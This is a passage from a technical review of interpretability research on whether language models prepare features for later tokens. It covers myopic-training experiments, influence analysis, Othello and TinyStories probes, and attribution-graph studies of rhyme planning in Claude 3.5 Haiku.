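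$$\text{out}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\Big( e^{q_i \cdot k_i}\, v_i + \sum_{j<i} e^{q_i \cdot \tilde k_j}\, \tilde v_j \Big), \qquad \tilde k_j = W_K \bar h_j, \quad \tilde v_j = W_V \bar h_j$$

$Z_i$ is the sum of the exponentials, so dividing by it makes the attention weights add up to one. Because the copies equal the originals, the change does not affect what a model with given parameters computes from a text. A myopic model attends to earlier tokens just as an ordinary model does and differs only in how it is trained.

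In "The bank was steep and muddy", an error in predicting "muddy" can still improve how the model uses the earlier words at the position of "and". The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ receive a gradient from that error because Wu and colleagues count them as part of the position that is reading, here "and". But the error cannot train the model to compute anything more at "bank" for use at "and". Information from "bank" can also reach "and" through "steep", and blocking the gradient at every attention step keeps it from flowing back along such indirect routes too.

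Wu and colleagues used the same construction to build two more models. To estimate the local bonus, they trained a new model that used the earlier tokens' keys and values from an ordinary model, which was already trained and kept fixed. For a baseline with no access to past states, they set the earlier tokens' keys and values to zero.

They also prove that gradient descent with only the diagonal terms reaches weights that meet the myopia condition if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and depends more on the weights at the current position than on those at earlier ones. A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point, but the loss of a real transformer is not convex, so the theorem supports the method in an idealised case.

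### Ten sines in advance

Wu and colleagues then built an artificial task in which preparation should pay off clearly. Each position *n* receives a random number $x_n$ from a normal distribution and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. The correct answer is

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\, x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1 \\ x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0 \end{cases}$$

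The sine of the current input never appears in the current answer. It can affect only the answers at the next ten positions, and only where the switch is on. With *p* = 0.01, about 90% of the sines affect no answer.

A model with two layers could solve the task in two ways. One is *pre-caching*, in which the first layer at each position computes $\sin(10 x_n)$ as soon as the input arrives. The second layer fetches the ten previous sines through attention and adds them. Each feed-forward network then has to compute a function of only one variable.

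In the *brute-force* method, the model prepares nothing in advance. When the switch is on, the second layer fetches the ten raw inputs and has to compute the sum of their sines, a nonlinear function of ten variables, in one step. Wu and colleagues cite error bounds for fixed-size networks that worsen exponentially with the number of variables. Those bounds may overstate the error here, because the sum splits into ten separate sines and a network about ten times as wide as one sine requires could compute it. But each feed-forward network in the models had only 512 units, and one sine that oscillates this quickly already takes many of them.

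For each of four values of *p*, Wu and colleagues trained one ordinary and one myopic model on 30 million sequences of 64 inputs. They then fitted linear probes to the hidden states of the ordinary models and found the steps of the pre-caching method. Before the first layer, the state at position *n* was correlated only with $x_n$. After the first layer, it contained $\sin(10 x_n)$ but no earlier sine. After the second, it also contained the earlier sines, and all ten sines were correlated with the same units in the same pattern, as one would expect if the state held their sum along one direction.

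The losses differed greatly. The table gives the Huber loss divided by *p*, which makes the rows comparable. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26.

| *p* | Sines that no answer needs | Ordinary model | Myopic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
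| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

At *p* = 0.3, the ordinary model removes nearly all of the error, while the myopic model removes less than a fifth. Wu and colleagues think the myopic model may be running a crude version of the brute-force method. At *p* = 1, the myopic model does no better than always answering zero.

More training would probably not have helped the myopic model. Its loss stayed at its starting value throughout the run, while the ordinary model's loss was near zero for most of it, according to a reply by one of the paper's authors in the LessWrong post *Distillation of Do language models plan for future tokens* (2024).

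The ordinary models computed the sines even where nine out of ten were useless, which is good evidence that training can produce features purely for later positions. In this task, though, the preparation barely interferes with the current prediction, because a position whose own answer is $x_n$ only has to copy a number, leaving most of its first layer unused. The experiment therefore does not show that a model will give up accuracy on the next token to improve its predictions of later ones.

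The myopia gap as defined differs from the gap as measured. A network that carried out the pre-caching method exactly would make no errors at any position. No other weights at the current position could improve on it, so it would meet the condition for a myopic model, and the gap as defined would be zero. The trained myopic model still fails, because no gradient leads it to this solution. The experiments therefore measure how much worse a model performs when training never rewards preparation, including preparation that would not have worsened the prediction at the current position.

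Rofin and colleagues later used myopic training on another artificial task that shows the same weakness. The first ten tokens of each sequence are random. The next ten come from whichever tokens most often followed "A" in the first half. The first attention layer has to mark every token that comes right after an "A", and the second has to collect the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, and myopic models never learned the task. Two-step circuits like this are common in language models. In real text, however, knowing the previous word also helps predict the next one, so myopic training still encourages such marks. This may be why the weakness is much milder on language.

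### Zeros as working space

If preparing for later tokens interferes least with predicting the next token when that token is easy, preparation should be most visible at positions where there is nothing to predict. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts that models will use most of their computation at such positions to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues tested something close to this with multiplication. They wrote each number with its last digit first and padded it with zeros, so that 73 became "3 7 0 0". Because the zeros come after the digits, a model could use their positions to work on the product.

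In the experiment with numbers of up to five digits, the myopic model multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 39% of the time when each number was padded to five places, but only 5% of the time when each was padded to ten. The ordinary model improved with the longer padding and reached 99%. This fits the idea that ordinary training teaches the model to use the filler positions and myopic training doesn't. Wu and colleagues attribute the myopic model's decline to the longer input, which makes it harder for attention to find the right digits.

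Pre-caching also mattered without extra padding. In a separate run with numbers of up to eight digits, the ordinary model multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, compared with 26% for the myopic model.

### GPT-2 with and without pre-caching

For natural language, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a collection of web text. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the true next token. Raising *e* to the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

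| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 26.6 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30.0 |
| Local myopic, reading the ordinary model's past states | 3.26 | 26.0 |
| No access to past states | 5.33 | 206 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12. Access to past states lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so the myopic model keeps about 94% of the benefit even though its earlier positions were never trained to help later ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of GPT-2's use of past states.

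The 94% is high partly because the baseline is weak. A model that sees only the current token predicts so poorly that almost any use of earlier words looks like a large gain. The myopic model's perplexity is 13% higher than the ordinary model's, a substantial difference between two models of the same size trained on the same text.

Wu and colleagues also compared the two models at each position in a sample of 100,000 tokens from books. The myopic model was better at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier text to draw on and it can use all its capacity to predict the next token. It soon fell behind as the amount of earlier text grew. The ordinary model seems to lose a little accuracy early in a text and gain back more than that later. Both models were trained on passages of only 64 tokens, so the 0.12 is an average over short contexts and might well be larger for models that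 read thousands of tokens.

### What a small gap leaves open

A small gap means that a model could do almost as well without pre-caching, but the ordinary GPT-2 may still pre-cache. The same prediction may be possible either with features prepared in advance or with whatever features earlier positions happen to contain, and ordinary training can lead to either.

The local bonus was meant to address this gap, because it concerns one particular model. It is very small, at 0.02, and Wu and colleagues infer that ordinary training does not give up much next-token accuracy to prepare for later tokens. They report one loss per model and no variation across repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable a difference of 0.02 is. The bonus is also defined using the best possible replacement weights. A model trained for one pass over the data may not reach them, in which case the true bonus is larger.

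Even a bonus of exactly zero would not rule out pre-caching. It would only mean that preparing for later tokens does not worsen prediction of the next one. The sine task shows that a model can pre-cache even when the bonus is tiny. The bonus cannot exceed the ordinary model's loss, which at *p* = 0.3 was only 0.0030 after normalisation, yet the probes found a prepared sine at every position. The GPT-2 figure is therefore good evidence about how much preparation harms next-token prediction, but weak evidence about how much preparation occurs.

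Preparing for later tokens can do more harm to next-token prediction when training demands more of it. *LightMTP* (2026) compares models that learn to predict several coming tokens as well as the next one. It uses linear probes on the last layer to measure how well each model's states predict future tokens, then divides the loss in next-token quality by the gain in future-token prediction. Two existing methods lost about a hundred times as much next-token quality per unit of gain as the best variant of the paper's new method. At the model size tested, adding more information about future tokens eventually made next-token prediction worse. Ordinary training may stop adding such information while it still does little harm. The comparison is imperfect because the last layer has to produce the next-token prediction, so competition for space should be greatest there. Preparation for later positions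 can sit in the middle layers instead.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a system could switch to a locally myopic model for important tokens, or near the end of a text, where few tokens remain to prepare for. With a bonus of 0.02, a model like GPT-2 would gain very little from the switch.

### Does the gap grow with size?

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The difference in loss between the myopic and ordinary versions grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards, and scores on standard benchmarks showed a similar pattern. They conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

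Wu and colleagues started from the finished Pythia models because they had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch. They trained them further on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens, once with all the gradient terms and once with only the diagonal ones. Before its first update, each "myopic" model was therefore identical to the ordinary model, including any features that the original training had developed for later positions. Their losses diverged only as the further training changed the weights.

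This can distort the result in either direction. If many prepared features survive the extra training, the converted model still benefits from them and the measured gap is too small. If large models keep more of them than small ones do, the true trend is steeper than the measured one. But the extra training might destroy prepared features faster than later positions learn to manage without them. Part of the gap would then be temporary, and that part could be bigger in a larger model with more such features to lose, even if the model could eventually learn to predict just as well without them.

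The training settings do not cleanly separate the possible explanations for the growing gap. All the models saw about 640 million tokens, or roughly 46 per parameter for the smallest model and 0.2 for the largest, so the largest had much less data relative to its size from which to rebuild. The batch size also shrank from 512 sequences to 64 as the models grew, so the 2.8-billion-parameter model received about 156,000 updates, while models with up to 160 million parameters received about 19,500. The learning rate was the same from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, so it can't explain the growth of the gap in that range, but the number of updates quadrupled there.

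*Distillation of Do language models plan for future tokens* responds to a reviewer who asked whether equal training is unfair to the myopic model. It argues that any unfairness would only make the myopic model look worse, which strengthens the finding of little pre-caching in GPT-2. This is right for GPT-2, where the conclusion rests on a small gap between the models, but the conclusion for the Pythia models rests on a large gap, which the same unfairness would exaggerate.

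Continuing the myopic training would help distinguish the cases. The gap should shrink if it came from temporary damage and widen if surviving features had kept it small. Training both versions from scratch at several sizes would avoid the problem.

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had already run a similar experiment. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, they trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters on the same data, tuning the training settings separately for each architecture. Myopia reduced performance only a little at the smallest size, but the reduction grew with model size. The post mentions no conversion from finished models, so incomplete conversion probably does not explain this trend, and the separate tuning removes another possible source of bias. But the post gives no numbers, describes the experiments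 as preliminary, and warns against treating them as strong evidence. We think the two sets of results together make it more likely than not that the harm from myopia really grows with model size, but they don't show by how much.

Model size is not the only thing that affects the gap in loss between models trained with and without myopic training. Rofin and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on children's stories and measured a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it, a gap about six times that of GPT-2.

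## Which features are learned for the sake of later tokens

The loss gap between ordinary and myopic training measures how much pre-caching helps a model as a whole, but it doesn't identify which features depend on pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues studied pre-caching one feature at a time. They call a feature useless for the next token if some optimal next-token predictor would not compute it. The label applies to a single position. In "Peter opened the", the fact that Peter is male is close to useless for predicting the next word, but it becomes useful when the model later has to choose between "he" and "she".

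### Three routes for the training signal

Rofin and colleagues divide the training signal for the state at one position into three parts. For the state at "bank" in "The bank was steep and muddy", the *direct* part comes from the error in predicting the next word, "was". The *pre-cached* part comes from errors in predicting later words, such as "muddy", and reaches the state through attention. The *shared* part, the source of circuit sharing, bypasses this state but still changes the weights that all positions use. If the riverside sense of "bank" helps predict the next word, "fishing", in "sat on the bank fishing", the model may learn to compute that sense from this example and then compute it in "The bank was" as well.

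To separate the parts for a state at position *i* and layer *k*, Rofin and colleagues compute the gradients twice, the second time treating that state as a constant that passes no gradient back. Write $\ell_j$ for the loss at position *j* and $\ell_j^{\text{sg}}$ for the same loss with the gradient stopped at the chosen state. Then

$$G_{\text{direct}} = \nabla_\theta \ell_i - \nabla_\theta \ell_i^{\text{sg}}, \qquad G_{\text{pre-cached}} = \sum_{j>i} \big(\nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}}\big), \qquad G_{\text{shared}} = \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\text{sg}}$$

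The stopped terms cancel in the sum, so the three parts add up to the ordinary gradient.

The shared part is whatever remains after the other two, so it covers more than its name suggests. If training shapes a feature at "steep" because the position of "and" reads it, that is pre-caching at "steep", but it counts as shared for the state at "bank". The shared part also includes signals from later positions that read "bank" below layer *k*, because those paths bypass the state at layer *k*. A large shared part is therefore compatible with a lot of pre-caching elsewhere in the model.

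Myopic training removes pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues removed sharing by using one set of weights for positions before some point *m* and another for positions from *m* on. Later positions still attend to earlier ones, and gradients still flow back from the later positions to the earlier ones. When myopic training is added, the first set of weights learns nothing from the second part of the text.

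### Adding up influence over a training run

These restrictions show what happens when a part of the signal is missing. Rofin and colleagues also wanted to know how much each part contributes in an ordinary training run. They start from the distance between a feature's current value and its final one. If $\theta^*$ are the weights at the end of training, the *feature mismatch* on a given text is

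$$R(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big( \langle w, h_i(\theta)\rangle - \langle w, h_i(\theta^*)\rangle \Big)^2$$

Plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient from the weights. For a small step, the part *G* of the gradient then lowers the mismatch by about $\eta$ times

$$I(G) = \langle \nabla_\theta R,\; G \rangle$$

This inner product is the *influence* of that part. A positive influence moves the feature towards its final value and a negative one moves it away. At the end of training the mismatch is zero, so the influences at all steps *t* together account for the mismatch at the start:

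$$R(\theta_0) \approx \eta \sum_t \big( I_{\text{direct}} + I_{\text{pre-cached}} + I_{\text{shared}} \big)$$

Suppose a feature starts at 0 and ends at 1. The mismatch starts at 0.5. If the direct part removes 0.3 over the whole run and the pre-cached part removes 0.25, the shared part must have added 0.05, so on balance it pushed the feature away from 1.

The method needs a second training run to compute the influences, because the direction *w* comes from a linear probe on the finished model. Rofin and colleagues therefore trained each model again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, and recorded the influences as they went. They also had to adapt the calculation to their optimiser, Adam, which steps along a running average of past gradients and scales the step separately for each weight. They kept a separate running average for each of the three parts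 of the gradient and applied the same scaling to all three, so that the three steps add up to the model's actual update.

Influence describes the training run that took place. It does not predict what would happen if one of the parts were removed, because training would then take a different path, and another part might produce the same feature.

### Two counting tasks

Two artificial tasks served as a check, both with two-layer models and a vocabulary of three tokens. In *Majority*, the first ten tokens are random, and the next ten come from whichever tokens were most frequent among them. A single attention head can solve this by weighting every position equally. In *Conditioned Majority*, the second half depends on the tokens that most often followed "A", so the first layer has to mark every token that comes after an "A".

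During the random first half, neither the running count nor the mark helps to predict anything. The table gives the accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Ordinary | Separate weights for each half | Myopic | Myopic with separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The 0.76 is less impressive than it looks because, with three tokens and frequent ties, a random guess would be right close to half the time, and the most frequent token overall is often also the most frequent one after "A".

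The model still learns Majority under myopic training because the count becomes useful for predicting the next token at the tenth position. The direct signal trains the count there, and because the weights are shared, the model also computes it at earlier positions. The measured influences are consistent with this, since the shared part had the most influence on the count in the first half, and this reversed at the tenth token. The mark in Conditioned Majority never becomes useful for predicting the next token.

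Probes on the first layer found both features weakest in the myopic models with separate weights, and lifting either restriction made the features easier to read. In Conditioned Majority, however, the models with separate weights for each half represented the mark slightly better than the ordinary models, which share weights. Pre-cached influence produced the mark's representation in the models with separate weights, while the influences in the ordinary models had no clear pattern. Rofin and colleagues suspect that shared gradients from the second half led the ordinary models to a less robust shortcut.

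### Othello squares that don't matter yet

In the board game Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and another of the player's own, and the trapped tiles then change sides. A model trained on lists of moves is given only the squares the players chose, but the legal next moves depend on who owns each tile. Earlier studies decoded the board from the hidden states of such models. Later studies found this representation fragile, especially for different boards that allow the same next moves.

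Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation for both findings. They count an occupied square as useful if switching its owner would change the set of legal next moves. A square in a crowded corner may not become useful until five moves later, when a line to it opens up. They trained a six-layer model on about five million random games and fitted linear probes to its hidden states. The probes were more accurate on useful squares than on useless ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth.

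The influences on the two kinds of square also differed. The table gives 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the signal | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the interval for direct influence includes zero, so there is no reliable evidence that predicting the next move helped the model learn them. The pre-cached and shared influences are both positive, and the shared influence is larger, with an interval centred on 6.4 compared with 1.8 for the pre-cached influence. The model therefore learns these squares, but from a weaker total signal, which explains why the probes read them less well.

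In a separate experiment, myopic training of an Othello model was much less stable, ended with worse performance and left a far weaker representation of the board, although those figures might suggest that the model could manage without pre-caching. The two results may be compatible because the shared part is so broad. The influence on one state counts everything the model pre-cached at other positions as shared, whereas myopic training stops pre-caching at every position at once.

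The Othello figures come from a single training run, so the intervals do not reflect how much influence would vary between runs. Rofin and colleagues measured influence only for the 16 central squares and at every fourth move to save computation. The values were noisy and changed over the course of a game. Direct influence seemed to decline relative to pre-cached influence in later moves, but the researchers want more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

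### Syntax without pre-caching

In their language experiment, Rofin and colleagues trained ten ordinary and ten myopic models on 64-token excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple vocabulary. The average loss was 3.29 for the myopic models and 2.53 for the ordinary ones, or perplexities of about 27 and 13.

They then asked which features the myopic models lacked. The candidates were the ten most common parts of speech (such as noun and verb), the ten most common grammatical relations (such as subject and object), and a token's position in the original story. Position is hard to determine from an excerpt because the model has to infer from the content whether the story is beginning or ending.

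For nearly all of these features, probes did about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, direct influence on the grammatical features clearly exceeded pre-cached influence at every layer. Position in the story was the exception, with pre-cached influence exceeding direct influence in the second and third of the four layers. This pre-cached influence began partway through training, which Rofin and colleagues take as a hint that the model was developing a circuit that uses the feature.

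They conclude that a model can learn simple syntax without pre-caching. Their features make this a rather easy test, because the word itself often indicates its part of speech, and a few preceding words usually determine the rest. Agreement between a verb and a distant subject would have been a harder test. They also describe pre-caching as necessary for coherent text, but they measured the loss in predicting existing stories. The probes also don't account for most of the 0.76 difference in loss. Position in the story can hardly explain that much by itself, so the myopic models must lack other things that they didn't probe for.

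### Why the gap is larger than in GPT-2

Wu and colleagues had found a gap of only 0.12 for GPT-2. The two experiments both used passages of 64 tokens and trained from scratch, but they differ in most other respects:

| | GPT-2 | TinyStories model |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Web passages from MS MARCO | Children's stories |
| Layers and width | 12 layers, 768 numbers per position | 4 layers, 128 numbers per position |
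| Training passages | 4.6 million, once each | 256,000, about four times each |
| Updates to the weights | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |

Neither paper explains the difference. Model size alone is an unlikely explanation, because the gap grew with size in the Pythia models, and by that trend a tiny model should have a tiny gap. The text is a more plausible explanation, because children's stories repeat the same few names and objects, which should favor circuits that find an earlier mention and copy what followed it. Such circuits need two layers of attention, with the first preparing information for the second. Short training could also contribute. The loss curves separated very early, but after 1,000 updates it is hard to tell whether a model is learning slowly or has reached its limit.

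The two papers also describe blocking the gradient differently. Wu and colleagues stop the gradient before computing the keys and values, so the matrices that compute them still learn from errors at later positions. Rofin and colleagues write that stopping it after computing the keys and values is enough. Taken literally, this means those matrices would learn only from each position's attention to itself. The model would then have trouble learning which earlier words to look for and what to take from them, even if the hidden states at those words already contained everything it needed. This would restrict the model more than preventing pre-caching alone, and it would widen the gap. Neither paper discusses this as a possible cause.

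Training the same small model on the same stories, with the gradient stopped at each of the two places in turn, would show how much the choice of place matters. Until someone runs that comparison, we would not treat 0.76 as a measure of how much predicting children's stories depends on pre-caching. The failure on Conditioned Majority is less open to this doubt, because the mark in that task does not help predict the next token, wherever the gradient is stopped.

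### The ratio of later to immediate effects

Retraining a large model to record influences would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Rofin and colleagues worked with the finished weights. They took the sparse features of a public autoencoder for layer 15. For each feature, they collected texts on which it is strongly active, set it to zero at the token where it peaks, and measured how the model's predictions changed over the following ten tokens. Let $d_j$ be the change in the prediction made at position *j*, measured by the KL divergence between the probabilities with and without the feature. The ratio is

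$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i} d_j}{d_i}$$

where *i* is the position of the intervention. The denominator is the effect on the immediate next token, and the numerator adds up the effects on the later ones. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.2 and the later ones by 0.1 in total, *Q* is 0.5. Rofin and colleagues dropped features whose removal changed very little anywhere, which left 14,565 of 16,384.

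They argue that, near the final weights, *Q* approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. Both parts of the gradient pass through the same hidden state, so they differ in how a change in that state affects the later losses and the immediate one. If the model also predicts the data perfectly, the increase in loss after an intervention equals the KL divergence.

No real model meets that condition exactly. The argument also assumes a small change to the state, but setting a strongly active feature to zero can be a large one. The proof also cancels a matrix from the ratio as if it were an ordinary number, which is correct only in special cases, such as when changes to the weights can move the hidden state equally easily in every direction. *Q* is therefore safer as a description of what a feature does in the finished model than as evidence of why the model learned it. A feature could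 have arisen because it was useful at later positions and only afterwards become useful for the next token.

### Code at both ends of the scale

The features with the most extreme ratios mostly concern code and other formal text. The highest ratio, about 13,700, belongs to a feature for class and method definitions in programs. Other features with high ratios respond to control flow, function calls, software licences and colons. The features with the lowest ratios, from 0.002 to 0.013, respond to compiler directives, French pronouns, the article "An" and HTML code that refers to scripts. The low ratio for "An" makes sense because the word strongly restricts what can come next and has little effect after that.

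A test on all the features confirmed the pattern. Rofin and colleagues used a language model to sort the features by their automatically generated descriptions into formal features, which relate to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure, and the rest. They then fitted a log-normal distribution to each group's *Q* values. One standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 5 for the formal features and 3.4 for the rest. So formal features are more spread out in both directions, rather than simply more pre-cached than others.

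Steering gave some support for the pattern in high-*Q* features. When Rofin and colleagues strengthened these features at every token, Gemma wrote more code and punctuation than average. They found no such effect for low-*Q* features.

Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal text requires pre-caching because the model has to imitate a computing device, such as a parser that tracks the structure of a program. This is plausible, but *Q* could also reach extreme values because the next token in code is often almost certain. Removing a feature then barely changes the immediate prediction, so the denominator of *Q* is close to zero and even a moderate later effect makes the ratio enormous. The researchers also average *Q* over several texts, so one text with a tiny denominator can dominate the result. A value of 13,700 probably reflects a very small immediate effect more than a very large later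 one. Comparing formal and ordinary features at equally predictable tokens would separate the two explanations.

### Pre-cached features and look-ahead

Future Lens read later tokens from a hidden state in GPT-J. If pre-caching makes this possible, the features with high *Q* should contain the information about those tokens. Rofin and colleagues tested this prediction in Gemma. They trained linear maps from the hidden state at layer 15 to tokens up to five places ahead, keeping Gemma's own output layer fixed. They then identified the directions in the hidden state that each map relies on most and measured how closely each sparse feature aligns with them.

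This alignment correlated negatively with *Q* for every map. Features that mainly affect later predictions contributed less to look-ahead than features that mainly affect the next prediction.

Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In their view, look-ahead arises because predictions at different positions need similar features. For example, the features that lead a model to predict "New" also help it predict "York".

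The result also separates pre-caching from look-ahead. A pre-cached feature can be needed for later tokens without determining any of them by itself. In the artificial task with the ten sines, the model needed each sine for later answers, but one sine gives only a poor estimate of the sum of all ten. Similarly, a model needs to remember an open bracket in a program to close it at the right place, but the bracket alone does not determine the token three places on. We would expect features of this kind to produce high pre-caching with little look-ahead.

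The finding comes from a single layer of one fairly small model, so it is uncertain how far it extends. Linear maps can also miss the kind of information that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found further ahead on some tasks with a non-linear measure. Finally, alignment is a geometric measure, and Rofin and colleagues did not run the more direct test of removing the high-*Q* features to see whether the maps' predictions became worse.

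The negative correlation is also an average over thousands of features, most of which have nothing to do with choosing a particular word in advance. If a few features became active only at the end of a line of verse and represented the coming rhyme, they would barely affect it. Rofin and colleagues write that look-ahead comes "not from implicit planning". This is therefore reasonable for what linear maps recover from ordinary text, but too broad for everything a language model does.

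## Choosing a later word and fitting earlier words to it

Rhyming verse is a natural place to look for such features because the last word of a line has to match a sound from the line before. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" when the most probable token was chosen at each step.

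A writer could improvise most of this second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or choose "rabbit" first and write towards it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers expected the model to improvise and set out to show that it does not plan its rhymes. They thought they would find two parallel paths meeting at the last word, one for rhyme and one for meaning.

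### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

Lindsey's team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the outputs of several layers. They put it in place of the model's feed-forward networks and added an error term for everything it failed to reproduce, so the resulting stand-in matches Claude on this one text. They used the stand-in to compute an *attribution graph*, a map of which active features strengthened or weakened which others in producing a particular output token.

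An important part of the path back from "rabbit" in the graph leads to the line break after "grab it", where the model had not yet written any of the second line. Features at "it" activate features for rhymes with that sound. These activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". Other features favour words that share the "ab" of "grab". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features from the line break strengthen features that promote "rabbit" as the next token.

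The same features also influence words in the middle of the line. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features strengthen features that are typically active before phrases such as "like a", and these promote "like". A comparison makes it easy to mention a rabbit in a line about a hungry man.

### Suppressing "rabbit" and injecting "green"

Because the graph describes the stand-in, it gives only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed features at the line break in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme had changed too, dropping the comparison that suited a rabbit. They also injected a "green" feature, which they had found in a different poem and which is active on that word in many kinds of text. The model then wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although this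 broke the rhyme. To estimate how likely each ending was, they sampled the whole line 500 times per experiment.

The researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token after another, and the last word changed only when they did this at the line break. This is evidence that a strong injection of "green" doesn't simply make the model write "green" wherever it is applied. If it did, injecting it nearer the end of the line should have worked at least as well. At later positions, the model seems to get the planned word from the line break. That makes the line break a *planning site*, a place where changing the hidden state changes a later word.

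In a broader test on a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green", and the model ended its line on the injected word in 70% of cases. Very few of these lines would have ended on either word by chance, so the features clearly can control the ending. The 70% does not measure how well the earlier words fit that ending. In one published success, a first line about moonlight is followed by "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow" and "verdant" both suggest the last word. In another, about a bot named Claude, the second line is "who tried to be helpful and green", and no earlier word in it suggests "green". One line written under the "rabbit" injection ends on "hare", so that feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

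### What the graphs leave out

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the transcoder had no features for some of the planned words or the model does not always plan. The graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, which covered poems and other tasks. They call their case studies existence proofs and warn that the selection is biased towards what their tools can detect.

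The graphs also keep attention weights fixed at their values from the actual run, so they show what information moved from the line break to the last word but not why the last position attended to the line break. If a planned word also works by changing where the model attends, the graphs don't show that part of the mechanism. This gap affects the experiments on Claude's output less, because they measure what the model writes. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) presented a way to explain attention weights through pairs of interacting features and added this information to the graphs.

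Models can also improvise, as the much smaller Gemma-2-2B seems to have done when it continued the same first line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) searched the model's predictions for each word of this line and found no feature that both represented a coming word and shaped the words before it. Some of the features behind "habit" represented sounds such as "et", and others represented compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promote "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. The model seems to have combined the two kinds of cue at the end of the line, much as the Anthropic researchers had expected Claude to do.

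### Forward and backward planning

The "rabbit" example illustrates both of the conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for planning. They call the first *forward planning*, in which a representation causes the model to produce the later word at least two tokens further on, and the second *backward planning*, in which it also causes a context that suits that word. Let *r* be the representation of a later word *t*. Let $c_r$ be the words the model writes before *t* when *r* is active, and $c_0$ the words it writes when *r* is not. The two conditions then amount roughly to

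$$P(t \mid r) > P(t \mid \text{no } r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(t \mid c_r) > P(t \mid c_0)$$

where everything except the context is the same on both sides of the second inequality.

Forward planning alone is a weak requirement, as the "Austin" example showed, and backward planning alone is also not enough. A representation of "accountant" could make "an" more likely without affecting which noun the model chooses, in which case it would be a cue for the article rather than a goal.

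Evidence that a model fits earlier words to a later one should also show that the earlier words suit the later word, not only that they change. Nainani and colleagues count a feature as planning if it represents a later word and suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one more token before the later word, and removes the later word. They applied this test to 60 programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B had solved and found planning in some predictions and improvisation in others. In one task, the model writes a comma after the name of a list, which lets it add a sorting instruction that contains "1". When they suppressed a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. This looks like preparation, since the "1" could not be added without the comma. In another task, suppressing a feature for "2" made the model write a function that calls itself instead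 of a formula. The "2" disappeared along with the formula, so the feature may have influenced the choice of method without being a plan to write that digit.

### "An" because of "accountant"

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the first sound of the next word. A causal decoder completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose the article before it writes "accountant". It can get the article right only by guessing or by representing the noun first, whereas a masked model asked to fill in the article can read the noun.

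Hanna and Ameisen built 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, 353 that call for "a" and 105 that call for "an". Each prompt began with one completed example. They tested Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they reported recall separately for each article. Recall for "an", for example, is the share of descriptions calling for "an" for which the model predicted "an".

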